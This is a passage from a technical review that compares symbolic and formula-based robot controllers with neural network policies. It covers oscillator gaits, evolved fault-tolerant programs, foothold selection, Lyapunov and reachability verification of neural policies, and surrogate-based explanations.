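The amplitude a, the offset b and the phase shift φ are constants for each joint. The phase p advances at one rate while the sine is positive and the leg swings, and at another while the foot is on the ground. All joints share these two rates. Engineers call such a controller *open-loop* because nothing that happens to the robot changes the targets. The PD controller underneath still uses feedback from each joint's position and velocity.

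For Swimmer, a chain of links with two joints that moves through a fluid, the whole controller is

target₁ = sin(3.90t)

target₂ = sin(3.90t + 5.97)

where t is the time in seconds. Each joint swings 0.62 times a second, and the second one runs 18 degrees of phase behind the first. That small lag is what moves the body along. When Raffin and colleagues forced the joints to move exactly in step and searched for the other constants again, the return was −82, compared with 356 for the full method.

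They compared the oscillators with neural policies and with linear policies from Mania and colleagues' random search. Each method had one million simulation steps and ten random seeds. The table gives average returns for the linear policies, the oscillators and two neural methods.

| Task | Linear policy | Oscillators | Oscillators, three times the practice | PPO network | SAC network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
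| Ant | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 267 | 356 | 357 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

PPO's figures for Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them is probably a copying error. The linear policies are also hard to compare, because Raffin and colleagues trained them without the reward's bonus for staying up. Even so, SAC is far ahead on every task except Swimmer. The oscillators do about as well as PPO with, on average, 800 times fewer constants, and they have 27,000 times fewer than SAC. They trained in two minutes on an ordinary processor, while SAC took 80 minutes, or 30 with a graphics card.

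Surprisingly, a one-legged hopper can keep going without detecting whether it is falling. This is partly because, as McGeer's passive walkers showed, the body and its landings can steady a gait without input from the controller.

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted one sensor's readings by adding noise, fixing them at zero, or fixing them at a large constant value. SAC's return dropped quickly, while the linear and PPO policies lost less of theirs. The oscillators' return didn't change because they don't use the sensor. When Raffin and colleagues trained SAC with noise on that sensor, the policy learned to ignore it and most of the loss disappeared, which suggests that the sensor was never needed. Random pushes of 5 newtons, about 50 per episode, did lower the oscillators' return.

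The same team tested both kinds of controller on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints and springs between its motors and legs. In simulation, the SAC network reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators 0.55. On the robot, the network walked at only 0.04 metres per second, while the oscillators reached 0.36, the fastest walk recorded for that machine. The network had learned to send rapidly changing commands that worked in simulation but that the real motors could not follow. The oscillators have fewer than 25 constants and produce smooth commands by design.

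This comparison deliberately left out the usual remedies, such as varying the simulated body during training or penalizing jerky actions, and networks trained with them do walk on real robots. It shows that a network can exploit its simulator at least as badly as the pendulum formulae did under a different integration scheme. Raffin and colleagues also point out that their oscillator controller can't recover from a fall, hold its course after a disturbance or follow a goal, and they recommend combining it with feedback.

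### A program that survives a broken leg

In *Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch*, Kelly, Park and colleagues (2023) evolved a program to control a simulated four-legged robot, the 12-motor Unitree Laikago, which must change its gait when a leg fails without being told of the failure. Their system, AutoRobotics-Zero, starts from minimal random programs, mutates them, swaps parts between them, and keeps the ones that make the robot walk furthest or stay up longest. In each ten-second episode, all three motors of one random leg stop working at a random moment, and the leg hangs loose.

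Because a program could avoid falling by standing still, Kelly and colleagues set both scores to zero for any program that survived more than 400 of the 1,000 steps but earned less than 50 points of reward.

They ran the search 20 times, and only runs in which programs could define their own small functions produced a controller that coped with any broken leg. In tests of 100 episodes per leg, the best one avoided falling whichever leg broke, although it struggled to keep moving forwards when the front left leg broke. The best small feedforward network kept walking only when the back right leg broke. A recurrent network, which has memory, stayed up only on an undamaged robot.

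These networks were a modest baseline. Kelly and colleagues trained them by random search and stopped after a million trials for lack of time. PPO did much worse in their experiments, and they left out its results. Learned controllers have since handled similar faults on hardware, while the results for the evolved program are still only from simulation. In *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots*, Hou, Tu and colleagues (2024) report a controller that kept a real SOLO8 robot walking at roughly the commanded velocity when joints lost power or locked. In their experiments, it also coped with faults in two joints of the same leg at once. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) cites several more learned controllers for broken legs from 2021 to 2025.

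The program fits in fewer than 40 lines, but it is not easy to read because it has 608 constants and keeps many values in memory from one step to the next. Kelly and colleagues published only a first analysis. The observations enter the program at one point, where it combines them into a single number. It then compares that number with two thresholds that rise and fall in a steady rhythm, and the results put each moment into one of four classes. On a healthy robot, the classes follow a regular pattern. When a leg breaks, the pattern changes, and Kelly and colleagues conjecture that this change triggers the new gait.

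They could explain a smaller program in full. It balances a pole on a cart while the track tilts, the motor weakens and the joint stiffens. With u for the last action and o for the four observations, it computes in order

s₀ = a·s₂ + u

s₁ = s₀ + s₁ + b·u + V·o

s₂ = s₀ + c·s₁

u = s₀ + W·o

where V·o and W·o are weighted sums of the observations. The three s values carry over from step to step, and s₁ keeps a running total. Kelly and colleagues show that this is a generalised form of PID control, which adds an accumulated error to the spring and damper terms of PD control. The running total is useful because the cart measures the pole's angle relative to itself. If the track tilts, balancing requires a different angle, and a single observation doesn't reveal which one.

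This program has 11 constants, compared with more than 4,500 for the recurrent network. When the changes were sudden, searching for programs worked better than training the network. When they were gradual, the best recurrent network did at least as well as the programs on every change and better on the tilting track. Controllers trained only on an ordinary cart did not cope with the changes, whichever method produced them.

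### Rough ground

Neural policies are furthest ahead of formulae at choosing footholds on broken ground, which none of the walkers above had to do. A network by He and colleagues learned which parts of its terrain map matter for the next step. With this network, ANYmal-D crossed real stepping stones, gaps, shifting debris and a beam 19 centimetres wide. The humanoid GR-1 walked along a row of uneven stones, and in another test sped up from 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second on a shaky beam. In simulation, both robots completed an unfamiliar obstacle course in every attempt, despite disturbances and errors in the map.

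Some of the recoveries would be hard to specify in advance. When ANYmal-D's feet slipped into loose debris, it supported itself on a knee. GR-1 once stood on a stone with no room for its next foot, so it switched feet with a small hop and reached the next stone.

He and colleagues also compared their controller with a hybrid, in which a planner with explicit equations picks the footholds and a network follows them. In simulation, their controller succeeded 26.5 per cent more often over all the training terrains. The hybrid succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on small stones and on beams 15 centimetres wide, because its planner rejects any surface smaller than a fixed threshold. An engineer can find and lower that threshold, though it is less clear that the planned steps would then be safe.

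Formulae have reproduced only parts of this. Raffin and colleagues' oscillators reproduce a gait's rhythm on a real robot, and Fransen and colleagues' formulae add feedback from the body and legs in a two-dimensional simulation. Kelly and colleagues' program changes a simulated robot's gait after an injury. Raibert's hand-designed law placed the feet of real machines. No searched or distilled formula covered here chooses footholds from a map, and Acero and Li list policies that perceive the terrain as future work.

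The size of the map helps to explain the gap. With three observations, there were 128 possible three-token formulae. With the 1,248 numbers in ANYmal-D's map, there are 6.3 million, but each can use at most two of those numbers. A foothold depends on the heights of many neighbouring points, so a useful formula would have to be much longer. The network built by He and colleagues first summarizes the ground around each point and then weighs the points against one another. Someone could write a short formula using those summaries, but a network would still have to produce them.

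### What a formula saves in hardware

The case for small controllers is strongest on very small robots, such as the DelFly, a flapping-wing drone that often weighs less than 30 grams and has a few watts of power. In their Delft bachelor's thesis, *Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, Bakker and Mohammad (2025) set out to train a network to fly it and to distil the network into a formula for a reconfigurable chip. They used SINDy, as Buriani and colleagues did, but fitted it to the network's actions instead of the motion of a body.

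They reached this goal only for the pendulum. Over ten episodes the network averaged a return of −169. A polynomial of 56 terms scored −182 and one of 13 terms scored −212, a modest loss given that the episodes varied by more than 100 points. The constants in these polynomials are sums or differences of powers of two, so the chip can replace slow multiplications with shifts. To multiply by 3.75, for example, it takes four times the number and subtracts a quarter of it.

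Bakker and Mohammad also tried building the formula only from pieces of the form (A + B)·C + D, which suited the chip best because its arithmetic blocks can compute each piece in one clock cycle. The return fell to between −1,072 and −1,118, so these formulae could not control the rod.

A reader also can't judge the constants in the 13-term polynomial without knowing how its inputs are scaled. If its x and y are the cosine and sine of the angle, then near upright it acts like a spring of about −2.6 sin θ. The coefficient has to exceed 5 in magnitude to keep the rod up, so the rod should fall, but it stayed up in the tests. The thesis's plots show cosines of magnitude 3, so the formula evidently takes rescaled observations, as the linear policies do.

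On a simulated DelFly, none of the training methods learned anything, so there was no network to distil. Bakker and Mohammad suspect an error in their equations for the drone. A companion thesis, Constantinou and Verstraete (2025), *A Sparse and Hardware-Optimized Pipeline towards Attitude Control of a Flapping-Wing Drone*, turned the pendulum formula into a chip design. Its optimisations cut the design's use of arithmetic blocks by 40 per cent on average, but that figure doesn't compare the formula with a network. Both theses argue plausibly that a formula would help such a drone, but neither reports a flight test with one.

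On larger robots, symbolic controllers save computation, but the savings are seldom decisive. Kelly and colleagues' program needs at most 2,080 arithmetic operations per decision, while their two networks need more than 5,000 and 18,000. However, a laptop-class processor already runs ANYmal-D's far larger policy.

### Losses and gains by property

The table sets the losses against the gains, with a result for each. "Memory" means the number of constants that the controller stores.

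| Property | What formulae lose | What formulae gain |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Acero and Li's formulae fell within a few gait cycles, and Raffin and colleagues' oscillators scored 2,400 on HalfCheetah against SAC's 10,538 | Fransen and colleagues' shared formulae covered 14.3 with 128 legs, against 13.8 for a network with the same sharing |
| Terrain | He and colleagues' networks crossed real stepping stones, beams and debris, which no searched formula here has done | Raibert and colleagues' hand-designed laws took a two-legged machine up and down stairs |
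| Perception | Acero and Li left policies that perceive the terrain to future work | Raffin and colleagues' oscillators kept their full return when a sensor failed |
| Robustness | Pushes lowered the return of Raffin and colleagues' oscillators, which also cannot recover from a fall | Kelly and colleagues' program stayed up whichever leg broke, in simulation |
| Compute | Fransen and colleagues' formulae took 91 times as long to train as the shared network with 128 legs | The same formulae needed 19 nanoseconds per decision with two legs, against 487 for an ordinary network |
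| Memory | Bakker and Mohammad's most chip-friendly formulae scored below −1,000 on the pendulum, against −169 for the network | Raffin and colleagues' real quadruped walked with fewer than 25 constants |
| Editability | Acero and Li did not interpret their formulae of up to 90 terms, and Kelly and colleagues only began to interpret their walking program | Every constant in Raffin and colleagues' oscillators is an amplitude, an offset, a phase shift or a rate |

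## Can a neural policy be understood or verified without replacing it?

None of the formulae described so far can choose footholds on broken ground, so anyone who wants to know what a robot like ANYmal-D will do there has to study its network directly. Much of control theory still applies to a network with thousands of constants, because it needs only the policy's outputs and derivatives, which a computer can calculate as easily for a network as for a formula.

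### The spring and damper inside a network

Close to an equilibrium, almost any smooth system behaves like a linear one. Let s be a small deviation of the state from the equilibrium and a the small change in the action that goes with it. Then

s′ = As + Ba

where the table A gives the effect of each state variable on the next state, and B gives the effect of each action. The policy is nearly linear there too, so a = Ks, where K is the table of derivatives ∂π/∂s. Each entry of K is the change in one action for a small change in one state variable. Together the two equations give

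s′ = (A + BK)s

The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude below 1, the same condition that applies to the step-to-step map of a gait. The test uses only K from the policy.

For the pendulum, the first equation is

θ′ = 1.0375θ + 0.05ω + 0.0075u

ω′ = 0.75θ + ω + 0.15u

Near upright, any smooth policy that gives no torque when the rod is upright and motionless is approximately u = −pθ − dω, where u is the torque, θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. Here p acts as a spring and d as a damper. The balancing formula has p = 8 and d = 2, and its eigenvalues are 0.90 and 0.78, so upright is stable. For any other such policy, upright is stable if p is above 5, d is above 0, and d + 0.025p is below about 13.46. The last condition is needed because the simulator holds each torque for 0.05 seconds, so a very strong damper overshoots.

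Moens's network has a p and a d as well. By the chain rule, the derivative of its torque with respect to the observations is

W₄D₃W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

where each D is a table of the slopes of the 64 tanh curves in one layer, taken at the state in question. Software for training networks computes such products all the time. The result has one entry per observation. A small lean changes sin θ but hardly changes cos θ, so the entries for sin θ and ω are −p and −d. No single one of the 8,641 constants holds either number, but an engineer can measure both and apply the same three conditions. If the network holds the rod slightly off vertical, the engineer first has to find that resting angle and take the derivatives there.

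A formula still has two advantages over a network. Its constants can stay as letters, as in the CartPole calculation, and a reader can tell how far from the equilibrium its derivatives hold. The balancing formula's p and d barely change before the motor reaches its limit, whereas a network could have a p of 8 at upright and 3 at a lean of 5 degrees. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that partly addresses this problem, since it can compute guaranteed bounds on a network's derivatives over a region of states.

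A walking robot's policy has a different K at each decision, so at 50 decisions a second, a half-second stride uses 25 versions of K. The table for the whole stride is the product of the 25 tables A + BK, with an extra factor for each footfall. If the policy also takes its own previous action as input, those 12 numbers join the state, and the Go1's table grows from 36 rows to 48. These calculations are routine for a computer and don't require a readable policy. As with any gait, the eigenvalues only cover small disturbances.

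### An energy that must fall

To cover larger disturbances, engineers look for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every motion, like the energy of a system with friction. If V always decreases, the system has to end up at the equilibrium, where V is zero.

For the balanced pendulum, one can write V down:

V = 9(1 − cos θ) + ½ω²

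The first term is the energy stored in the spring effect that the formula creates, and the second is the energy of motion. In continuous time, the balancing formula gives the rod an acceleration of −9 sin θ − 6ω, and V changes at the rate −6ω², so V never rises. V stops falling only when the rod is momentarily still, and a leaning rod starts moving again at once.

This argument assumes the motor can deliver the torque the formula requires. The motor can do so wherever V is at most 0.18, and since V can't rise, a rod that starts in that region stays in it. The region includes every rod that starts at rest with a lean of up to 11.5 degrees. The rod actually recovers from leans of up to 23.6 degrees, so the certificate is correct but covers only about half the range. The region that can be proved safe is normally smaller than the basin of attraction.

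Nobody can derive a Lyapunov function V by hand for a controller with thousands of constants, so the usual method is to train a second network to serve as V. The training program repeatedly samples many states and penalises the network wherever V is not positive or does not fall. This tests only the sampled states, so a *verifier* has to check that the conditions also hold between them.

### How a verifier covers every state

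Li and colleagues explain how their verifier, α,β-CROWN, does it. The engineer picks a box of states around the equilibrium and a level ρ. The verifier then tries to prove that every state in the box meets one of two conditions:

1. V is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the region that the engineer wants to certify.
2. V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ in the next time step, and the next state is still in the box.

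If this holds, a robot that starts with V below ρ has a smaller V one step later, so it is still in the region and the same argument applies again. With κ at 0.1, V drops below 1 per cent of its starting value within 44 steps.

The box contains infinitely many states, so the verifier bounds each operation in the calculation between two straight lines. The ReLU function, for example, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs from −1 to 3, it never rises above the line 0.75x + 0.75 or falls below the line 0. Working back from the result to the state, the verifier combines such lines into one linear function that never exceeds the quantity of interest in the box. This function is lowest at a corner of the box, so if it is positive there, the proof is complete for the box. If not, the verifier cuts the box in two and tries each half. A well-placed cut can make the lines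 fit exactly, because the ReLU is simply x for inputs from 0 to 3.

Linear bounds are tighter than the interval arithmetic that Cyranka and colleagues used because they preserve information about what each quantity depends on, so x − x comes out as exactly zero. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method produces a proof, a counterexample, or neither if time runs out.

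*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its program lists all the regions in which V is linear and checks each one separately. Within a region, checking that V is positive only requires checking the corners, and V has a constant slope, so the only nonlinear part left is the motion of the controlled robot. Each region that fails yields a counterexample, and the program retrains V on these counterexamples until none remain. The paper also proves that checking such a V is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

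Very close to the equilibrium, V and its rate of change both approach zero, and rounding errors make the check unreliable, so verifiers leave out a small region there. In Yarbrough and colleagues' comparison, the size of this region ranges from about 0.1 for one competing tool to a millionth for their own. The eigenvalue test can usually establish stability inside the region, but a rigorous proof must also show that the basin implied by the test covers the region.

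A certificate also holds only for the dynamics the engineer wrote down. Li and colleagues handle pushes and other disturbances by giving the verifier an extra input that may take any value within limits. Suppose V would fall by the fraction κ in every step without a push, but a push can add up to v to it. At the edge of the region, where V equals ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v, which does not exceed ρ as long as v is at most κρ. However, each extra input adds a dimension to the box, and verifiers struggle as the number of dimensions grows.

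### What teams have verified

The table lists a few recent results to give an idea of the scale. It includes Yarbrough and colleagues' systems and a planar quadrotor (a drone that moves in a vertical plane) from *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026).

| System | State variables | Controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Network with two layers of 6 units | 11 seconds |
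| Two-joint arm | 4 | Network with four layers of 64 units | 53 minutes |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | None fixed | 8 minutes to over 6 hours, depending on the verifier |
| Epidemic spreading through ten linked groups | 10 | None | 77 seconds |

The ten-variable epidemic is the largest of these but has no controller. The time given for the quadrotor covers only the decrease of V, and its V provides a weaker guarantee. It ensures that there is always some action that lowers V, but does not show whether a particular network would choose that action.

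The arm is therefore the most relevant case for robots. Its network has about 13,000 constants, more than Moens's, so network size alone is not a barrier. The certified region is small. It covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of a horizontal, outstretched pose and joint speeds of up to 22.5 degrees per second. The 53 minutes is close to the team's one-hour limit. A competing method from Li's group either certified an extremely small region of the arm's states or produced no certificate.

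Most of the 53 minutes goes into finding V, since checking a finished V once takes 143 seconds. A verifier that finds rare mistakes also helps the search. One candidate V for the arm was wrong in a single region. Yarbrough and colleagues' program found the error in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took almost 53 minutes, and a third verifier ran out of time.

Verifiers can handle much larger systems if the parts are only loosely connected. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports a certificate for a column of 50 vehicles. Verifying it took 18 minutes on average, whereas repeating the full training and verification ran for more than four hours. It is less clear whether this approach would work for legged robots, because the legs all pull on the same trunk. Random disturbances also make verification harder. *Training with Hard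 Constraints* (2026) gives certificates for systems with random noise, but the method that builds the guarantee into training is still limited to five dimensions.

None of these systems has legs or touches the ground. Yarbrough and colleagues assume smooth dynamics, which rules out rigid foot strikes because they change the robot's velocities instantly. An engineer could instead model the ground as a stiff spring. Its force would be a ReLU of how deep the foot has sunk in, and verifiers can bound a ReLU. But stiff springs make the next state very sensitive to the present one, which loosens the bounds. Verification also gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Cutting a box in half along each of the arm's four variables makes 16 boxes, while cutting along each of the Go1's 36 makes about 69 billion. A gait also needs a V that is zero along a whole orbit, not at a single point.

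Even for benchmarks, teams often simplify the physics. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a planar quadrotor under neural control, but a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone replaces its equations of motion, so a proof for that benchmark applies to the network's approximation of the drone.

Replacing the neural policy with a formula would simplify only the controller, but a verifier has to bound a quantity that also depends on the dynamics and V. Some short formulae would be harder to verify than a network. Deep symbolic policy's formula for the pendulum divides by cos θ, which is zero when the rod is horizontal, and no straight line bounds 1/x over an interval that includes zero. Near the horizontal, the verifier could use only the motor's limit, whereas a tanh network has finite bounds everywhere.

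### Where can the robot get to in the next second?

Sometimes an engineer only needs to know that the robot's trunk won't hit the ground in the next half second, not that the robot will eventually settle. *Reachability analysis* can show this without finding a V. It starts from a set of possible states and computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the robot can reach one step later, though it may also include some the robot can't reach. Repeating this step gives a tube around all possible motions. If the tube contains no dangerous states, the robot is safe for the period it covers.

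The computed tube of possible states can widen even when the real motions converge. Suppose a balanced pendulum follows its linear equations from a starting box 0.02 wide in both angle and angular velocity. After one step, the true set of states is a tilted parallelogram with 70 per cent of the box's area, but the smallest upright box that contains it has 116 per cent. If the engineer starts again from a new box at every step, the boxes eventually grow by about 2.6 per cent per step, or more than a hundredfold over a 200-step episode, although every real motion dies away. Treating ten steps as a single function largely avoids this growth, because the straight-line bounds then keep the link between angle and velocity, but the function is ten times as long.

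For guarantees without a time limit, Li and colleagues describe *barrier functions*. A barrier function is positive in the safe states and zero at their edge, and the verifier proves that it never falls below zero as the robot moves. This guarantees that the robot stays safe but not that it ever comes to rest, so a barrier function may suit a walking robot better than a Lyapunov function does.

### Explaining single actions

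Verification gives a yes, a no or a timeout, but doesn't explain why the network does what it does. Other methods are meant to describe the network's decisions in terms a person can follow.

*Saliency* methods score each observation by how much it affects the action in a given state. In the simplest version, the score is the derivative of the action with respect to the observation, so a saliency map of a controller with named observations is a row of K. For deep symbolic policy's CartPole law, the scores would be 10 for the pole's lean, 1 for its angular velocity, and zero for the cart's position and speed. If a network also had those zeros in many different states, an engineer could suspect that the cart would drift. The scores have different units, so 10 and 1 can be meaningfully compared only after scaling each by how much its observation usually varies.

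Saliency scores can mislead in the same way as the terms of a formula. In the CartPole law with added cart terms, the cart's position gets a score of +0.5, and the sign of that score is as misleading as the sign of the term itself. A high score can also have a trivial cause. The previous action ranked high in Acero and Li's models of walking policies, possibly just because the targets change smoothly.

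A *counterfactual* explanation identifies what would have to be different for the policy to act differently. Saulières notes that these explanations are under-represented in reinforcement learning research. For a rod at rest with a lean of 0.1 radians, the balancing formula gives a torque of −0.80. The counterfactual is that the torque would have been zero if the rod had already been moving towards upright at 0.4 radians per second. A computer can find counterfactuals for a neural network by searching nearby states.

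### Rules that stand in for a network

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the whole policy to explain it. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) builds surrogates for policies with continuous actions, such as motor torques. It runs the network, clusters the states visited, adds a little random noise to the cluster centres, and records the network's action at each resulting point. Clustering stops the states near the start of every episode from dominating the data.

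They then fit an *oblique* decision tree, in which each test compares a weighted sum of the observations with a threshold. An ordinary tree tests one observation at a time, so it needs a series of tests to approximate a slanted boundary that an oblique tree can represent with one. Each leaf holds a linear formula for each action, so it is roughly an average of K over its region. The program merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both well enough. Finally, it repeats the fit with states from the surrogate's own runs, which is the usual remedy when a recording covers too few states.

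For Mountain Car, this leaves two rules:

push = 0.8x + 0.4 in one region, and 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9 in the other

where x and v are the car's position and velocity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Three weighted tests separate the regions, and together the rules match the network's return. On nine control tasks, ORCAID's surrogates earned at least as much as ordinary trees and two other rule-based methods, with one small and statistically insignificant exception on HalfCheetah. They were also usually smaller. The largest task had 17 observations and 6 motors, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that bigger ones may need some way of reducing the number of observations.

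There is little evidence that people would understand ORCAID's rules. Six language models scored the surrogates on 15 questions, and the team left a study with people to future work. The language models scored ORCAID's rules higher than ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks. The exceptions were Hopper and HalfCheetah, the only tasks with legged robots.

A more serious objection to surrogates in general is that they can match the network's actions on the sampled states and still behave differently in closed loop. For example, the formula u = −3.45 sin θ copies the balancing formula's late torques but lets the rod fall. In Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' results, a closer fit to the network's actions did not always mean a higher return. A surrogate can also miss the network's own failures. The worst of these may lie in states that the network seldom visits, and a surrogate fitted to ordinary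 episodes contains no information about them.

An inaccurate surrogate can still be useful if someone tests its suggestions on the network itself. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues did this using symmetry, since a rule that works well in one region should often work well when mirrored in the opposite region. They let the mirrored rule override the network there and measured the return. Where the return went up, the network's own actions had been suboptimal.

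This found improvements on most of the tasks where the network was not already optimal. On the double pendulum, 38 per cent of the attempts raised the return, by 5 per cent at best. On Swimmer, 61 per cent did, by up to 4.2 per cent. On HalfCheetah, only 14 per cent did, by up to 2.9 per cent, and mirrored rules from an ordinary tree succeeded slightly more often. On Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a target, no attempt raised the return. The gains are small, and they are the best of 200 random mirrorings per surrogate, so chance may account for part of them. Still, an explanation here led to a better policy, which few methods in this field can show, and the improved controller is the original network with one readable patch.

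### Networks built for inspection

One can also study what each unit in a network does, rather than fit a simple model to the whole network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) did this for small networks in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They ran each policy, recorded the output of every unit in one layer, and fitted a decision tree that predicts a unit's output from the robot's state. Each path through the tree describes a situation, such as a high thigh position together with a fast-moving shin. They also trained a classifier to predict the situation from a unit's output, so that someone can interpret the unit on a robot that can't measure its full state.

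On HalfCheetah, one unit's output separated the phase of the gait with feet on the ground from the phase in the air, using the position of the back thigh and the velocity of the front shin. Another unit peaked when a foot touched down too early and the body was about to trip or flip forwards. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such units for early warning of a fall. This would add almost no computation on a real robot, because the network already calculates their outputs.

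Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of network, several with units that change continuously over time according to an equation. The easiest to describe were *neural circuit policies*, sparsely wired networks modelled on the nervous system of a small worm. On HalfCheetah, a decision tree needed 3.9 paths on average to describe one of their units, against 5.7 for an ordinary fully connected network, and each path was shorter. These measures come from earlier studies of how quickly people can read rules, and nobody tested whether people understood these networks. On Pendulum, training stopped once the return reached −500, whereas a good controller scores around −150, so some of the policies they described there were poor.

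A unit whose output correlates with tripping may not be what makes the robot recover. Testing this would require forcing the unit to a different value while the robot runs and checking whether the recovery fails. Wang and colleagues note two other limits. Their trees use the state from only one moment at a time, and a person chooses in advance which state variables a description may use.

In Emunds and colleagues' game-playing agents, readable rules choose among neural skills. Each skill is a separate network with its own reward, which a language model writes as a short program that a person can check. All the skills learn from the same recorded play, including those that were not acting at the time. In Seaquest, the standard agents mostly learned to shoot, while the new agents learned the intended skills more evenly. A person can read the reward program to learn what a skill is meant to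 do, but this does not guarantee that the skill does it. The same design might suit a legged robot, with one network for walking and another for getting up after a fall, but the experiments so far are all on games.

### What would a certifier need?

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, like many researchers in this field, motivate their work with regulation. They quote Article 13(3) of the European Union's AI Act, under which the instructions for a high-risk system must describe its capabilities "to provide information relevant to explain its output". On a plain reading, this requires information about the output, which for a controller is an action, but doesn't require a policy that a person can read. A symbolic controller would easily meet the requirement, and a saliency map or a set of ORCAID's rules might too.

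A certifier who wants to know whether a robot will fall over needs evidence about its behaviour, whether its policy is symbolic or neural. Test runs are the simplest evidence and work for any robot, including legged ones, but ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The result also applies only to ground and starting states like those tested. A Lyapunov certificate covers every starting state in its region, but only for a model of the robot's body, so the certifier would still have to check the model's masses, friction and motor limits against the real machine.

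Certificates should appeal to an outside inspector because checking a finished V is much faster than finding it, and the check doesn't depend on how either network was trained. A manufacturer could hand over the policy, V and the equations of motion, and the inspector could repeat the proof without trusting the manufacturer's tests. Ideally the inspector would use different software, but for the arm this isn't possible yet with the tools that Yarbrough and colleagues compared. They gave the same V to two other verifiers, and neither finished within an hour.
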